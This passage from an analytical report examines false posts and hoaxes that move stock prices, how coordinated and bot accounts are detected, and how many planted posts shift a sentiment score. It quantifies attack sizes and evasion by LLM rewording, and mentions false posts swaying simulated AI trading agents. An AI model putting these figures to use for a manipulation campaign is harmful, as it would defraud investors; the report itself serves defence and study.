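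Within minutes, the headline also appeared to have several sources. Reuters published it and cited CNBC, which had picked it up from X. A trading agent that checked for a second outlet reporting the headline would have found one, even though nobody had confirmed it.

### Did algorithms trade first?

Commentators have most often blamed algorithms for the 2013 fall, but their evidence is thin, and none of the accounts cited here relies on records of who sold. Gambini (2015) reports in *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* that observers identified the fall as computer-driven because of its speed. Dawn states that most of the sellers were computers and quotes Joe Saluzzi, a trader and outspoken critic of high-speed trading, who said that people would not have reacted this way. Two days after the tweet, Gandel (2013) was still asking in *Tweet Retreat* whether programs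 that read news had caused the crash.

As with James Craig's fake tweets, the speed of the selling is weak evidence that programs read the tweet, because a professional trader could have read its 12 words and sold within seconds. Programs probably did much of the selling, as they do much of the trading on any day, but they could have done so even if only a person had read the tweet. For example, a person might read it and sell index futures, which are contracts on the level of the whole index. A program that tracks the gap between futures and shares then sells shares, another sells because prices are falling, and a third cancels its offers to buy because prices have become too volatile.

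In the Vinci hoax, two journalists were the first to act on the release. Their headlines then went to terminals and data feeds used by both people and programs, and the regulator's decision does not separate people from programs. The cheers on the exchange floor on 7 April 2025 show that people there knew about the supposed pause, or at least the rally, by 10:12, but they don't show who had bought since 10:08.

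Regulators could find out more than journalists can. Since 2018, investment firms in the EU have had to identify in their transaction reports the person or algorithm behind each investment decision. A supervisor could compare the trade times in those reports with the time of a false post to see which came first. The supervisor would still need the firm's log of incoming text to tell whether a program had read the post or followed the price.

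### Why posts and prices are hard to untangle

Most posts lack the known start and clear denial of a hoax, so their effect on prices is harder to isolate. Suppose Halden Robotics rises 12% on a day when 300 people post about it. The posts may have attracted buyers, the rise may have attracted posts, or a new contract may have caused both. All three explanations would produce the same correlation between posts and price.

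Even when a post comes before a price move, the post may not have caused it. Someone who expects good results next week may post today, and the price may then rise because of the results. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes research in which writers of false articles favoured companies with complex accounts and published more in the days before quarterly earnings, when investors were paying closer attention. Those shares would probably have been volatile anyway, so comparing them with an average share on an average day would exaggerate the articles' effect.

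In *Fake News*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019) studied about 350,000 articles, genuine and false, on Seeking Alpha and Motley Fool, two websites where investors and freelance writers publish. In the three days from an article's publication, trading volume in the company's shares was 86% above normal. The figure dropped to 37% once they controlled for company announcements just before the article and for trading on the previous day. These two factors therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent effect, and other factors may explain some of the rest.

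### Paid articles and the SEC investigation

Kogan and colleagues had better evidence on a smaller set of articles. Rick Pearson, an industry whistleblower, went undercover and helped expose false articles that promoters had paid for, 171 of them by 20 authors about 47 companies. The researchers compared them with 334 genuine articles by the same authors. This removes some of the difficulty, because both sets come from the same website and writers, and a false claim contains no real news for the price to reflect.

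The false articles raised trading volume by about 50% more than genuine ones over three days, and price swings, after adjusting for those of similar companies, were roughly 40% larger. For companies as small as the smallest tenth on the New York Stock Exchange, prices rose by 8% on average over six months, but within a year they were 2.5% below where they started. If the articles had merely anticipated good news, the gain should have lasted.

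These numbers probably overstate the effect of a typical false article. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge that the SEC tends to pursue promotions that worked. Insiders also positioned themselves to profit, and small companies issued more press releases and regulatory filings around the time of the articles. Some of the 8% may therefore reflect the companies' own statements.

To look beyond the prosecuted cases, the researchers used a program to check all 350,000 articles for linguistic signs of deception. Articles it flagged as probably false did not raise trading volume more than others, except at small companies with many retail shareholders. But the program had missed 154 of the 171 articles known to be false. If it did as badly on the rest, the group it classed as genuine contained many false articles, which would hide a real difference.

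The researchers' most convincing test examined trading after the public learned of the SEC's investigation, so it did not require them to identify false articles. Trading in response to articles on the two websites fell by 5.2%, including trading on legitimate articles. The response to articles in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* did not fall in the same way. If investors had been reacting only to events at the companies, a warning about the articles should have made little difference. The published version, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), reports a 23.5% fall in volume for small companies.

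Researchers disagree about whether false articles move prices. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* also examined false Seeking Alpha articles and found that they drew much more attention than legitimate ones, and that commenters showed no ability to spot them. Yet Advisor Perspectives (2018) summarizes a study in which the price reaction to false articles did not differ statistically from that of a matched control group, over short or long periods. It concludes that the market discounted the false news.

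That conclusion depends on how prices responded to the legitimate articles used as a control group. If legitimate articles moved prices and false ones moved them equally, investors were fooled. In *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*, Moss interprets a later version of the work by Kogan and colleagues as evidence that investors react as strongly to false financial news as to real news. Moss's own example is Farmland Partners, an American company whose shares fell about 40% in 2018 after a pseudonymous Seeking Alpha article suggested that it might be insolvent. The company called the claims false and misleading.

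Whether false news is positive or negative may also matter. Arcuri and colleagues studied false news that outsiders started about US and European companies between 2007 and 2019. Negative items briefly lowered prices, while positive ones had no clear effect, and the results did not differ significantly between social and traditional media. The paid articles in the SEC's cases were mostly positive and did raise the prices of tiny companies, but they had months to take effect, and the companies often helped. An outsider without that time or help may find it easier to frighten shareholders than to attract buyers.

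### Bursts of tweets and bots

The economist Thomas Renault looked for pump-and-dumps in tweets about very small companies. According to CXO Advisory, he counted a burst when a day's tweets with a company's cashtag exceeded the average of the previous seven days by two standard deviations (a measure of normal variation). A burst also needed at least 20 tweets from 20 different users, so eight promoters posting all day would not have qualified unless at least 12 other users joined in.

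Renault found that prices rose sharply on the day of a burst of posts and fell back over the following week. The reversal was stronger when stock promoters' accounts had driven the burst, as one would expect from a pump-and-dump. This is only a correlation, though, because promoters may pick stocks that are already rising, and a sudden rise in a thinly traded stock often reverses without any promotion.

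Fan, Talavera and Tran studied much larger companies in *Social media bots and stock markets* (2018). They collected about 49 million tweets from 2015 to 2017 that named companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, and separated bots' tweets from the rest. In daily data, bot tweets were associated with more trading and more volatile prices but had no significant link to returns. Within the day, prices fell after bot tweets, but the effect vanished within 30 minutes. Tweets in general had a positive link to prices.

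The daily result differed between versions of the study. In a 2019 version covering 55 companies, Fan and colleagues found a significant relation between bot tweets and daily returns, so an auditor should put little weight on either result for daily trading. Many bots also just repeat headlines, so even a solid link between bots and prices would not show that false posts had moved prices.

### Retail investors and social media sentiment

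The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority, published *Social media sentiment and retail trading behaviour* (2026), which covers sentiment in general, whether or not the posts are honest. According to the paper, retail investors realize gains and sell more than they buy when sentiment is positive, but realize losses and buy more than they sell when opinions diverge.

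This doesn't fit well with the idea that cheerful posts make people buy. ESMA suggests that investors may be locking in gains too early. Rising prices could also explain the pattern without any influence from posts, since a rise makes people post cheerfully and gives them a profit to take. A promoter who needs buyers can't rely on a good mood alone and may do better with a specific claim, such as that a takeover is coming. An earlier ESMA analysis found only a temporary effect of sentiment on share returns, according to Finadium's *ESMA TRV examines social media risks to equity prices*.

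In the European Central Bank working paper *When the crowd speaks*, Wagner and Metzler built a daily sentiment indicator from more than eight million Reddit posts between 2015 and April 2026. Changes in the indicator carried some information about the next day's return on the S&P 500, especially when the market was falling. They scored the posts with ChatGPT 5.1 and compared it with FinBERT, which too often rated informal posts as neutral and missed slang and irony. The comparison does not cover the models OpenAI has released since.

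Better scoring also has a drawback for operators, because a model that scores forum slang correctly will also score a promoter's slang correctly. A campaign written in that slang might have barely affected FinBERT's scores.

### Small stocks and large ones

Small companies' share prices are much easier to move. Suppose investors trade $200,000 of Halden's shares on a normal day. A false post that leads ten people to buy $2,000 each adds 10% to the day's trading. If investors traded $5 billion of a company's shares a day, the same purchases would add 0.0004%. Small companies also have fewer analysts and professional investors who might notice that a claim is false and trade against it.

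Kogan and colleagues found that articles of any kind raised trading volume by about 81% at the smallest companies and 8% at the largest, although the gap narrowed when they limited the influence of extreme values. False articles had no measurable effect on the prices of large companies. The companies in the SEC's cases were tiny, with an average market value of $7.4 million.

Yet Vinci was one of the largest companies in France, and the tariff headline moved the whole American market. Capelle-Blancard and Renault (2018) also warn that false messages have manipulated the share prices of companies worth billions. The three hoaxes spread through channels that traders already trusted or watched closely, which were the news agency's own account, Bloomberg's terminals and Walter Bloomberg's feed. An article by an unknown author on Seeking Alpha did not have that advantage. The hoaxes also reported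 dramatic news that would have justified a large price move if true.

The effect also lasted longer at the smallest companies, where inflated prices took up to a year to come back down. Large securities recovered within minutes because many people were checking the claim and a spokesman could deny it quickly. A system that trades once a day would probably have missed the false news in 2013 and 2025, since the market had corrected long before the close, but it could hold an overpriced small stock for months.

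### Are people or machines the target?

Past manipulation suggests that manipulators mainly steer people and that machines only speed up the reaction. The promoters in the enforcement cases wrote for their followers. Kogan and colleagues found that a 10% increase in retail ownership was associated with a 7% larger trading response to false articles. The articles they studied date from 2015 or earlier, when very few retail customers had software that could read an article and trade on it, so retail ownership was a good stand-in for human readers.

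Their results after the SEC's announcement support the same conclusion. Readers used the words "fake" and "fraud" more often in comments, and trading on articles fell. People who hear about a fraud become suspicious of everything on the website, whereas a sentiment model goes on scoring articles as before until someone changes it. Programs that follow prices can still make the resulting moves faster and larger, which would explain the speed of the 2013 crash even if no program read the tweet.

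Wang and Saxena make the best case that machine readers are now a target in themselves. The 2013 hoax needed a trusted account, and it gave a supervised trading desk about three minutes to notice the mistake. A trading agent can act on a post from an unknown account without anyone checking it. Human followers disagree with one another and many ignore any given tip, but thousands of agents that read the same feed under nearly identical instructions may make the same trade at once. Ordinary customers of American brokers have been able to run such agents only since 2026, so data that ends in 2015 or 2017 can't show how these agents affect prices.

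The experiments support the first half of this argument, that false posts change agents' decisions. They don't show the second half, that the changed decisions move a market, because the agents traded in a simulation. To estimate the effect on a real market, one would need to know how many agents read the same post and how much money they control. In the simulation, a successful false post led an agent to commit about $16,000. If 1,000 real agents did the same, they would spend $16 million. That is about 0.3% of a day's trading in a stock with a daily volume of $5 billion, but more than twice the market value of the average company in the SEC's cases.

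If machine readers become worth targeting, campaigns will therefore most likely involve small stocks. However, a post can reach an agent only if the agent is already following that stock, and Interactive Brokers already bars autonomous agents from penny stocks. No post in the three hoaxes or the prosecutions is known to have been written for software, so the evidence of danger so far comes from tests of the agents and their growing use, not from a documented price move.

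Researchers will also need new ways to tell people's trades from programs' trades, because an order from a retail account no longer shows that a person made the decision. One option is to study articles that a news-scoring vendor has rated wrongly. If the vendor scores a plainly good news article as bad, people who read it should buy and programs that rely on the score should sell. The first few seconds of trading would show which group moved the price. Researchers could also study vendor outages, when people can still read the posts but programs that depend on the feed receive nothing.

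## Finding bots and coordinated accounts in a feed

Prosecutors in the Atlas Trading case had private messages in which the defendants discussed their plans. The operator of a sentiment system has only public posts and some account data, and must judge from those whether a set of accounts behaves more alike than independent people would. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Collect every post about the security, with its exact time, its links and cashtags, and whatever the platform discloses about the account.
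2. Score each account on its own for signs that software runs it.
3. Link accounts that share text, timing or targets, such as the same small stocks or websites.
4. Look for dense groups among the linked accounts.
5. Compare each group's activity with the security's price and trading volume.
6. Send the group and the evidence to a person, who decides what to do.

The detector should run before the filter that removes exact duplicates, because that filter throws away the easiest evidence of copying. It also needs the individual posts, not just totals. On Pump.fun, a site where people launch and trade crypto tokens, a token can have many replies and seem to have momentum even though few people are taking part, according to *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026).

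### Scoring accounts one at a time

A bot detector examines an account's profile, posting rhythm, contacts and language. Botometer, a tool from Indiana University, uses more than 1,000 such features to score each Twitter account from 0 to 5. It missed nearly all of the 1,140 Twitter accounts in a botnet that Yang and Menczer, also at Indiana University, identified in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023). The accounts promoted crypto and appeared to write their posts with ChatGPT.

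The botnet's operator carelessly let the software sometimes post ChatGPT's refusals to follow instructions. Yang and Menczer searched for a phrase typical of these refusals and found 9,112 accounts, but in a sample of 100, about three quarters seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. The botnet stood out because its accounts kept linking to the same three dubious news sites.

Each account looked ordinary on its own. Most were over seven years old, and they mixed original posts with replies, retweets and stolen selfies. The pattern was visible only in how they interacted with one another. On average, each followed about 13 others in the botnet, and any two were about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as two accounts in a comparison group. The version of Botometer that Yang and Menczer used predated ChatGPT. A detector trained on newer bots might do better, but it would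 still have little evidence to go on when each account behaves like a person.

### Why a group can be suspicious when no member is

Suppose two accounts each post about Halden in 10 different half-hours during a month, always while the market is open. Neither account would look odd on its own. A month of 21 trading days contains 273 such half-hours, so if their posting times were independent, the accounts would share an average of about 0.4 half-hours (10 × 10 / 273). If they share 8, chance is a poor explanation, and a much poorer one if 30 accounts overlap this way.

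Accounts that behave alike might all be reacting to the same news. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general method that allows for this. It starts by linking each account in a network to the features of its posts, which can be the half-hours in which they appeared, hashtags, images or links. Rare features get more weight than common ones. A standard formula, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times an account used a feature by the natural logarithm of a ratio, the total number of accounts divided by the number that used the feature. If 500 of 1,000 accounts post in the half-hour after Halden's results, the logarithm is 0.7. For a quiet half-hour in which only 10 accounts post, it is 4.6.

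The analyst then links the accounts directly to one another. The strength of a link is often the cosine similarity of the two accounts' weights, which runs from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical patterns. With equal weights, the two Halden accounts would score 0.8, because they share 8 of their 10 half-hours. The analyst keeps only the strongest links, and accounts that remain connected, directly or through others, form a group for a person to inspect.

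Pacheco and colleagues tried this on tweets about 25 cryptocurrencies that they considered vulnerable to pump-and-dumps. The tweets came from 887,239 accounts between January 2017 and January 2019. They dropped accounts with fewer than eight messages, compared posting times in half-hour windows and kept the strongest 0.5% of links. Some of the resulting groups were clearly promoting coins, claiming to have business intelligence and hinting that prices would rise. Other dense groups were posting spam or advertisements. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that were correctly flagged, was low because much of the data had nothing to do with crypto.

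The evidence that these groups moved prices is weak. In the week of 15 December 2017, one group posted synchronized tweets about three coins, Verge, Enjin and DigiByte, and the price of each spiked afterwards. But the coins might have risen anyway. The tweets were about prices that were already moving, and Bitcoin was near the top of a boom in which its price quadrupled in just over a month.

The method can find coordinated accounts even when they don't look like bots. Pacheco and colleagues checked bot scores in three other case studies, on shared account names, images and hashtags. In two of them, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans. An operator who removes only likely bots would miss those accounts.

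### Shared targets and cashtag piggybacking

The stocks an account promotes can also reveal that it is a bot or part of a coordinated group. In cashtag piggybacking, an account mentions a large, popular stock to draw attention to a small one. *Cashtag piggybacking* (Cresci, Lillo and colleagues, 2018) documented the practice in a dataset of about 9 million tweets from May to September 2017, mentioning 30,032 companies.

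Researchers counted hourly tweets about 6,689 stocks and found 1,926 peaks, hours in which a stock's count exceeded its average by more than ten standard deviations. About 60% of the tweets in these peaks were retweets, compared with 23% in the whole collection. Tweets in the peaks also named more companies, typically a few very large ones and many tiny ones whose shares trade outside the main exchanges.

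Cresci and colleagues then tested innocent explanations, such as a report on one industry, which might list many related companies. The companies in peak tweets were less related than those in other tweets. They also differed more in size than companies drawn at random from the same data.

To check who was posting, the researchers examined the 25,957 accounts behind the 100 largest peaks. Their detector turned each account's sequence of actions into a string of letters, somewhat like DNA, and looked for suspiciously similar strings. It classed 18,509 accounts, or 71%, as bots. Twitter later suspended 9,490 of the 25,957, or 37%. By the researchers' counts, it suspended 48% of the accounts the detector had flagged and only 8% of the others, which is good evidence that the detector was finding real differences between accounts. The 71% applies to the accounts behind the largest peaks, not to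 all accounts that tweet about stocks.

The operator of a sentiment system can reduce this kind of spam fairly easily by discounting posts that list many unrelated tickers, without classifying any accounts. Cresci and colleagues recommend detecting the promoted stocks directly, because classifying every user is slow.

### Comparing groups with the market

Pumps that crypto chat groups announce openly are easier to study than most campaigns. For *Identifying and Analyzing Cryptocurrency Manipulations in Social Media* (2019), Mirtaheri, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues collected 195,576 messages about coins from Telegram, a messaging app, along with 30.8 million tweets and prices at five-minute intervals. They labelled 1,557 messages by hand, trained a classifier on them and used it to identify 62,850 pump attempts.

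They then tested whether an outsider who couldn't read the chat groups could detect a pump attempt from tweets and market data. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model gives a real case a higher score than an ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. The average AUC was 0.74 with both kinds of data and 0.73 with tweets alone, so the market data added almost nothing. Market data worked better than tweets for predicting whether a pump would reach its target price. The price reached the target within an hour for fewer than 5% of pump messages.

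Mirtaheri and colleagues also report that 84% of the 179 most active accounts were suspended or probably bots. But their table lists 42% as suspended and 36% as having a high Botometer score, for a total of at most 78%. Their measure of activity is also loose, because it counts an account as taking part in a pump if it tweeted about the coin in the hours before the attempt. A harmless bot that posts coin prices all day would therefore rank among the most active.

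The number of pumps is also in doubt. In *PumpSense*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) reviewed all 283,017 messages from 39 groups known for pumps and found 2,246 announcements, fewer than 1%. They object that Mirtaheri and colleagues' figure implies a rate of about 30%. Part of the gap comes from definitions. Mirtaheri and colleagues counted only messages that named a coin, including tips that gave a buying price and a target, while Mahrous and Di Pietro counted only the message that starts a pump. But if the earlier classifier did label ordinary tips as pumps, the models trained on its labels learned to detect ordinary tips too.

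The best detector in *PumpSense*, a language model called BGE-M3, caught 78% of announcements, and 89% of its flags were correct. A GPT model caught 62%, and 68% of its flags were correct. Mahrous and Di Pietro name only one GPT version, GPT-4.1 from 2025, and did not test later ones. These detectors read the organizers' own chat groups, which a stock-sentiment feed seldom includes.

In *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity*, Moura, Paoletti and colleagues (2026) looked beyond known pump groups. They searched over 20 million messages from 14,499 public Telegram channels for days with unusually many mentions of a coin, then examined its price minute by minute. They used Bitcoin and stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value) as controls, so that they would not mistake a market-wide rise for the effect of a campaign. The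 December 2017 example lacks this comparison.

Researchers found 47 events consistent with pump-and-dumps, though nobody has confirmed that all of them were. The messages were indistinguishable from genuine discussion in wording, but they were extremely synchronized and came seconds before the price moved. A model that reads only the words could not recognize such a campaign. A price check helps the operator decide which groups to investigate first, but it can't prove manipulation.

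### How many flags are right

Suppose 2% of the 10,000 posts in a feed are coordinated, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 180 of the 200 coordinated posts and 490 of the 9,800 genuine ones, so only 27% of its 670 flags are correct. That percentage depends heavily on how common coordinated posts are.

| Coordinated posts among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
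|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 499 | 3% |
| 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

The same detector is therefore far more useful during a burst of posts about a tiny company than on an ordinary day for Apple. An operator can run it only on such bursts, or make it stricter so that it wrongly flags fewer posts. If 2% of posts were coordinated and the false positive rate were 0.5%, 79% of flags would be right, provided the detector still caught 90% of coordinated posts.

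To find bots, Yang and Menczer averaged the scores that OpenAI's 2023 AI-text classifier gave to each account's tweets. The method worked fairly well on a test set with equal numbers of bots and people, but when they applied it to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it labelled 815 as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" received a high score.

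A human reviewer should see the whole group of flagged posts at once, with its shared posting times, links and wording, next to the price and any company news. Reviewers can't reliably spot bots by reading posts one by one. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) asked over 1,000 people to tell bot posts from human posts in discussion threads, and the participants did poorly. Reviewing groups also saves work, because 670 flagged posts might come from only a few dozen groups.

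### Two newer detectors

*AIMM* (Neela, December 2025) combines several of these steps into one daily risk score for a stock. The score is based on the number of posts, their sentiment, the share from bot-like accounts, the similarity of their wording, and unusual prices or trading volume. The design is easy to inspect, but very little evidence supports it.

Neela tested AIMM on 33 labelled days of trading in individual stocks, only three of which were labelled as manipulation. These were days in 2021 when the prices of GameStop, AMC and BlackBerry were surging. Neela could not obtain Reddit data from that period, so he generated artificial data to match published descriptions of such episodes. The test therefore partly measures whether AIMM can find patterns that Neela put in the data.

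At its default threshold, AIMM flagged none of the three days. At a lower threshold, it flagged all three and none of the 30 normal days, but these samples are too small to show how accurate AIMM is. A detector that catches only half of all campaigns would still catch all three one time in eight, and one with a 5% false positive rate would flag none of 30 normal days about one time in five. The nine normal days that Neela lists by date all concern Apple or Amazon in 2024, so AIMM may only have distinguished a trading frenzy from calm trading in giant companies.

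The early warning for GameStop is also doubtful. The abstract reports a 22-day warning based on scores above 0.55, but elsewhere Neela gives 0.45 as the highest score that month. Other passages mention warnings of 14 and 9 days. On the GameStop data, a simple rule based on price and volume reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.65 for AIMM, but the rule gave no advance warning. Neela acknowledges most of these limits and describes AIMM as a tool for choosing what an analyst should look at. An auditor should not accept its scores as evidence that it works on a live feed.

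*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), published in PLOS ONE in November, tests ways to detect small campaigns written by LLMs. Grimme planted messages written by a GPT model in real social media data and compared several detectors. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, did best. Grimme then grouped the results by user, time and topic, which makes many flags on one topic in one afternoon stand out from scattered false flags.

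The method recovered the planted campaigns. It also found signs of growing AI-written text and coordination in data from the 2024 US presidential election, but Grimme had no list of real campaigns to check those results against. The study covered politics and did not test financial feeds, which are full of automated headlines and price alerts. Honest investors also use LLMs to write, so AI-written text is weaker evidence of a campaign in those feeds.

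### What detectors miss and whom they wrongly flag

LLMs make it easy to say the same thing in many different ways. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much this hurts detection of coordinated campaigns. They had an open-weights LLM write campaigns for groups of 5 to 20 invented channels, and added these to data from up to 195 real Telegram channels covering war in the Middle East. They therefore knew exactly which channels belonged to a campaign.

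| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy one text | 1.00 | Each channel has its own wording | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting time | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day per channel | 1.00 | One vague post a day per channel | 0.87–0.94 |

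Comparing meaning is clearly the best of these methods, but its scores in the last row overstate its performance. In those quiet campaigns, on average at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag 17% of the genuine channels, including nearly 30% of those that mostly relay news. It would probably also flag many genuine accounts that repeat financial headlines, though Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test any. Posting quietly also limits a promoter's influence, because a few posts barely move an average sentiment score.

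Genuine crowds can look coordinated. Thousands of investors may post within minutes of a company's results, and the share button on a news site gives them all the same text. In Pacheco and colleagues' study of hashtags, the largest group on one day was 404 accounts that had tweeted through the same gun-control app. It is also unclear whether all three of AIMM's manipulation days involved coordination. Neela describes the posts about AMC as organic-looking enthusiasm without clear signs of coordination, but counts that day as manipulation.

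People persuaded by a campaign are especially hard to distinguish from its members. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran a simulation in which some independent channels picked up the campaign's claims, and the detector wrongly flagged many of them. The fans who repeated Rybarczyk's alerts would pose the same problem. An operator who only wants a reliable sentiment score can limit each account's weight without deciding who is sincere, but a report to a regulator should distinguish followers from organizers.

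Hired people leave even less evidence than bots. They can write in their own words from accounts they have used for years, and the payment happens outside the feed. Like the people who were paid to write Seeking Alpha articles, they may also publish genuine work. An analyst could still compare whom they promote and when, but none of these studies tested a detector on paid posters in finance.

All of these methods also depend on data that platforms can withdraw. Yang and Menczer warned that the end of researchers' free access to Twitter data might make it impossible to repeat their study or find new botnets. Neela had to use artificial data after Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts, closed to outsiders in 2023. An operator who buys a feed should therefore check that the contract covers account identifiers and exact posting times, because finished sentiment scores alone can't be used to link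 accounts.

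## How many posts it takes to move a sentiment score

When detectors miss a campaign, its effect on the sentiment score depends on how many posts it adds, how extreme they are and how the system combines scores.

Suppose the sentiment score is a plain average of the scores of all posts. Let s be the mean score of the genuine posts, a the mean score of the planted ones, and e the planted share of all posts. The combined mean is (1 - e)s + ea = s + e(a - s), so the campaign shifts the score by e(a - s).

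Suppose 400 genuine posts about Halden average +0.10 on a busy day, and a campaign adds 100 posts that score -0.90 each. The planted share is 100 out of 500, or 0.2, and a - s is -1.0, so the score falls by 0.20 to -0.10. A campaign of 45 posts would be enough to turn the score negative, because they add up to -40.5 and the genuine posts to +40. But Halden's trader sells only when the score is below -0.30, which would take 267 planted posts. More extreme wording doesn't help the attacker much, since scores stop at -1, and the campaign would still need 229 posts at that score.

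A post's timing can matter more than its wording. According to IHS Markit's *Social media indicators in the UK*, some of the vendor's measures give the most weight to tweets that arrive just before it calculates the score. If the 100 planted posts arrive late enough to count double, the score drops to -0.23.

### Six ways to combine the same posts

The effect of other rules depends on how the genuine scores are spread. Suppose 160 of the 400 genuine posts score +0.50, 160 score 0 and 80 score -0.50, so the average is again +0.10. Each post comes from a different account, and a quarter of the accounts in each group are new. The table compares a careless campaign, in which five new accounts post 100 lightly reworded copies of five texts, with a careful one, in which 100 old accounts post one original text each.

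| Rule | No campaign | Careless campaign | Careful campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | +0.10 | -0.10 | -0.10 |
| Median | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trimmed mean (drops the top and bottom 20%) | +0.17 | -0.03 | -0.03 |
| One vote per account | +0.10 | +0.09 | -0.10 |
| Near-duplicates removed | +0.10 | +0.09 | -0.10 |
| New accounts count one tenth | +0.10 | +0.07 | -0.14 |

The plain mean uses every genuine post, but anyone who posts often enough can move it. The median, or middle score, stays at 0 in both campaigns. However, it was also 0 beforehand, so it misses the mild optimism that the mean reflects. It also fails abruptly, staying at 0 with 239 planted posts but falling to -0.25 with 240 and -0.50 with 241.

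The trimmed mean removes all 100 planted posts and still turns negative, because it also removes 100 of the 160 cheerful genuine posts at the other end. It discards even well-founded strong opinions, such as a detailed warning about a company's accounts. At the trading threshold, the median and the trimmed mean both protect Halden's trader less well than the plain mean. Pushing the score below -0.30 takes 267 planted posts with the mean, 241 with the median and 226 with the trimmed mean. A different mix of genuine scores could change that order.

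Both rules work better when honest contributors largely agree. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested them on a medical model trained jointly by participants, some of whom were fake. When a third were fake, averaging gave an AUC of 0.57, close to guessing, while the median gave 0.89. When ten were fake, about as many as were honest, the median's AUC fell to 0.50. Investors disagree far more than these participants did, so planted pessimism is much harder to distinguish from genuine pessimism.

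Giving each account one vote almost cancels the careless campaign, but accounts are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price of phone verification for a fake X account at $0.10, so verifying 100 would cost about $10. But verification can fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another.

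In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a rating system for AI agents on three blockchains, where identities cost almost nothing. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers on each blockchain as coordinated fake identities. On two of the three, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings left more than three quarters of the rated agents with no valid rating.

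One vote per account also discounts people who post often because they know a company well. Akimitsu and Hounyo (2026), in *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?*, model Twitter feeds as a mix of three groups: specialists who post repeatedly, people who post once and are partly following a fad, and automated accounts that post repeatedly but add no information. The rule reduces the influence of both the specialists and the automated accounts.

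An operator who buys only totals can still calculate the ratio of distinct accounts to posts, which Akimitsu and Hounyo use to estimate the share of repeat authors. In the Halden example, the careless campaign lowers that ratio from 1.00 to 0.81. A low ratio is only a reason to look closer, since enthusiastic specialists who post repeatedly would lower it too.

Removing near-duplicates works until the campaign uses an LLM to write each post differently. Many systems remove only exact copies. *More Mentions, Less Information?* (Zheng, 2026), for example, counts identical Reddit posts about a stock once a day but keeps reworded ones. Stricter removal discards genuine agreement. If 60 of the 160 cheerful Halden posts had shared one headline about a new contract, counting them as one would cut the genuine score from +0.10 to +0.03.

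Weighting posts by account history works worst against the careful campaign, because it discounts genuine newcomers but gives the campaign's old accounts full weight. The University of Cambridge reports that small vendors resell existing accounts or build up new ones by hand. The weighting also discounts posts from an employee who opens an account to report a problem.

Some systems may instead favour accounts whose past tips did well. *Unleashing Expert Opinion from Social Media for Stock Prediction* (2025) argues for following experts, partly because the crowd predicts badly. On StockTwits, a social network for investors, more than 85% of posts about a stock sometimes leaned the same way. Even on days with more than 30 posts, following the majority predicted the next day's direction no better than guessing. But a successful promoter also builds a good short-term record, since prices rise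 after each tip, so this weighting could favour the accounts an operator most wants to exclude.

### Thinly discussed securities

The planted share determines the shift, so the number of posts an attacker needs grows in proportion to the genuine discussion. With genuine posts averaging +0.10 and planted ones at -0.90, the plain mean gives these figures:

| Genuine posts that day | Planted posts to turn the score negative | Planted posts to push it below -0.30 |
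|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 |
| 40 | 5 | 27 |
| 400 | 45 | 267 |
| 4,000 | 445 | 2,667 |

Many securities attract little or no discussion on a typical day. According to Zheng, users of the Reddit forum WallStreetBets mentioned about 56 different securities per trading day in 2015–2019 and about 173 in 2020–2022, a small fraction of the thousands listed in the United States. *Inside the Mind of Investors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) counts an average of 24 StockTwits messages per stock per day and a maximum of 26,424. Three planted posts would turn the score negative at the average, while it would take nearly 3,000 at the maximum. In *Talking to Digital Twins* (2026), a study of financial influencers, the influencers posted nothing publicly about 14.2% of the stocks. If a system relied on their posts, a single planted one would determine the score for any of those stocks.

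Comparing a stock with its own past can make the problem worse. In IHS Markit's *Social media indicator review* (2018), the vendor adds up the scores of a stock's tweets over 24 hours and measures how many standard deviations the total is from its average over the past 20 days. It treats three standard deviations as extreme. If a quiet stock's total averages about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, two tweets at -0.90 push it 3.6 standard deviations below normal. If the standard deviation were 20 instead, it would take 67 such tweets to reach the extreme level.

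Some of IHS Markit's most extreme scores were based on only one or two tweets. When the company required more than three, the average number of stocks with extreme buy signals fell from 67 to 41, and the number with extreme sell signals fell from 28 to 15. The remaining signals were more profitable in its backtest, where the average gap between the returns of the buy and sell stocks from market open to close rose from 0.163% to 0.215%. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they suggest that requiring a minimum number of posts need not hurt performance.

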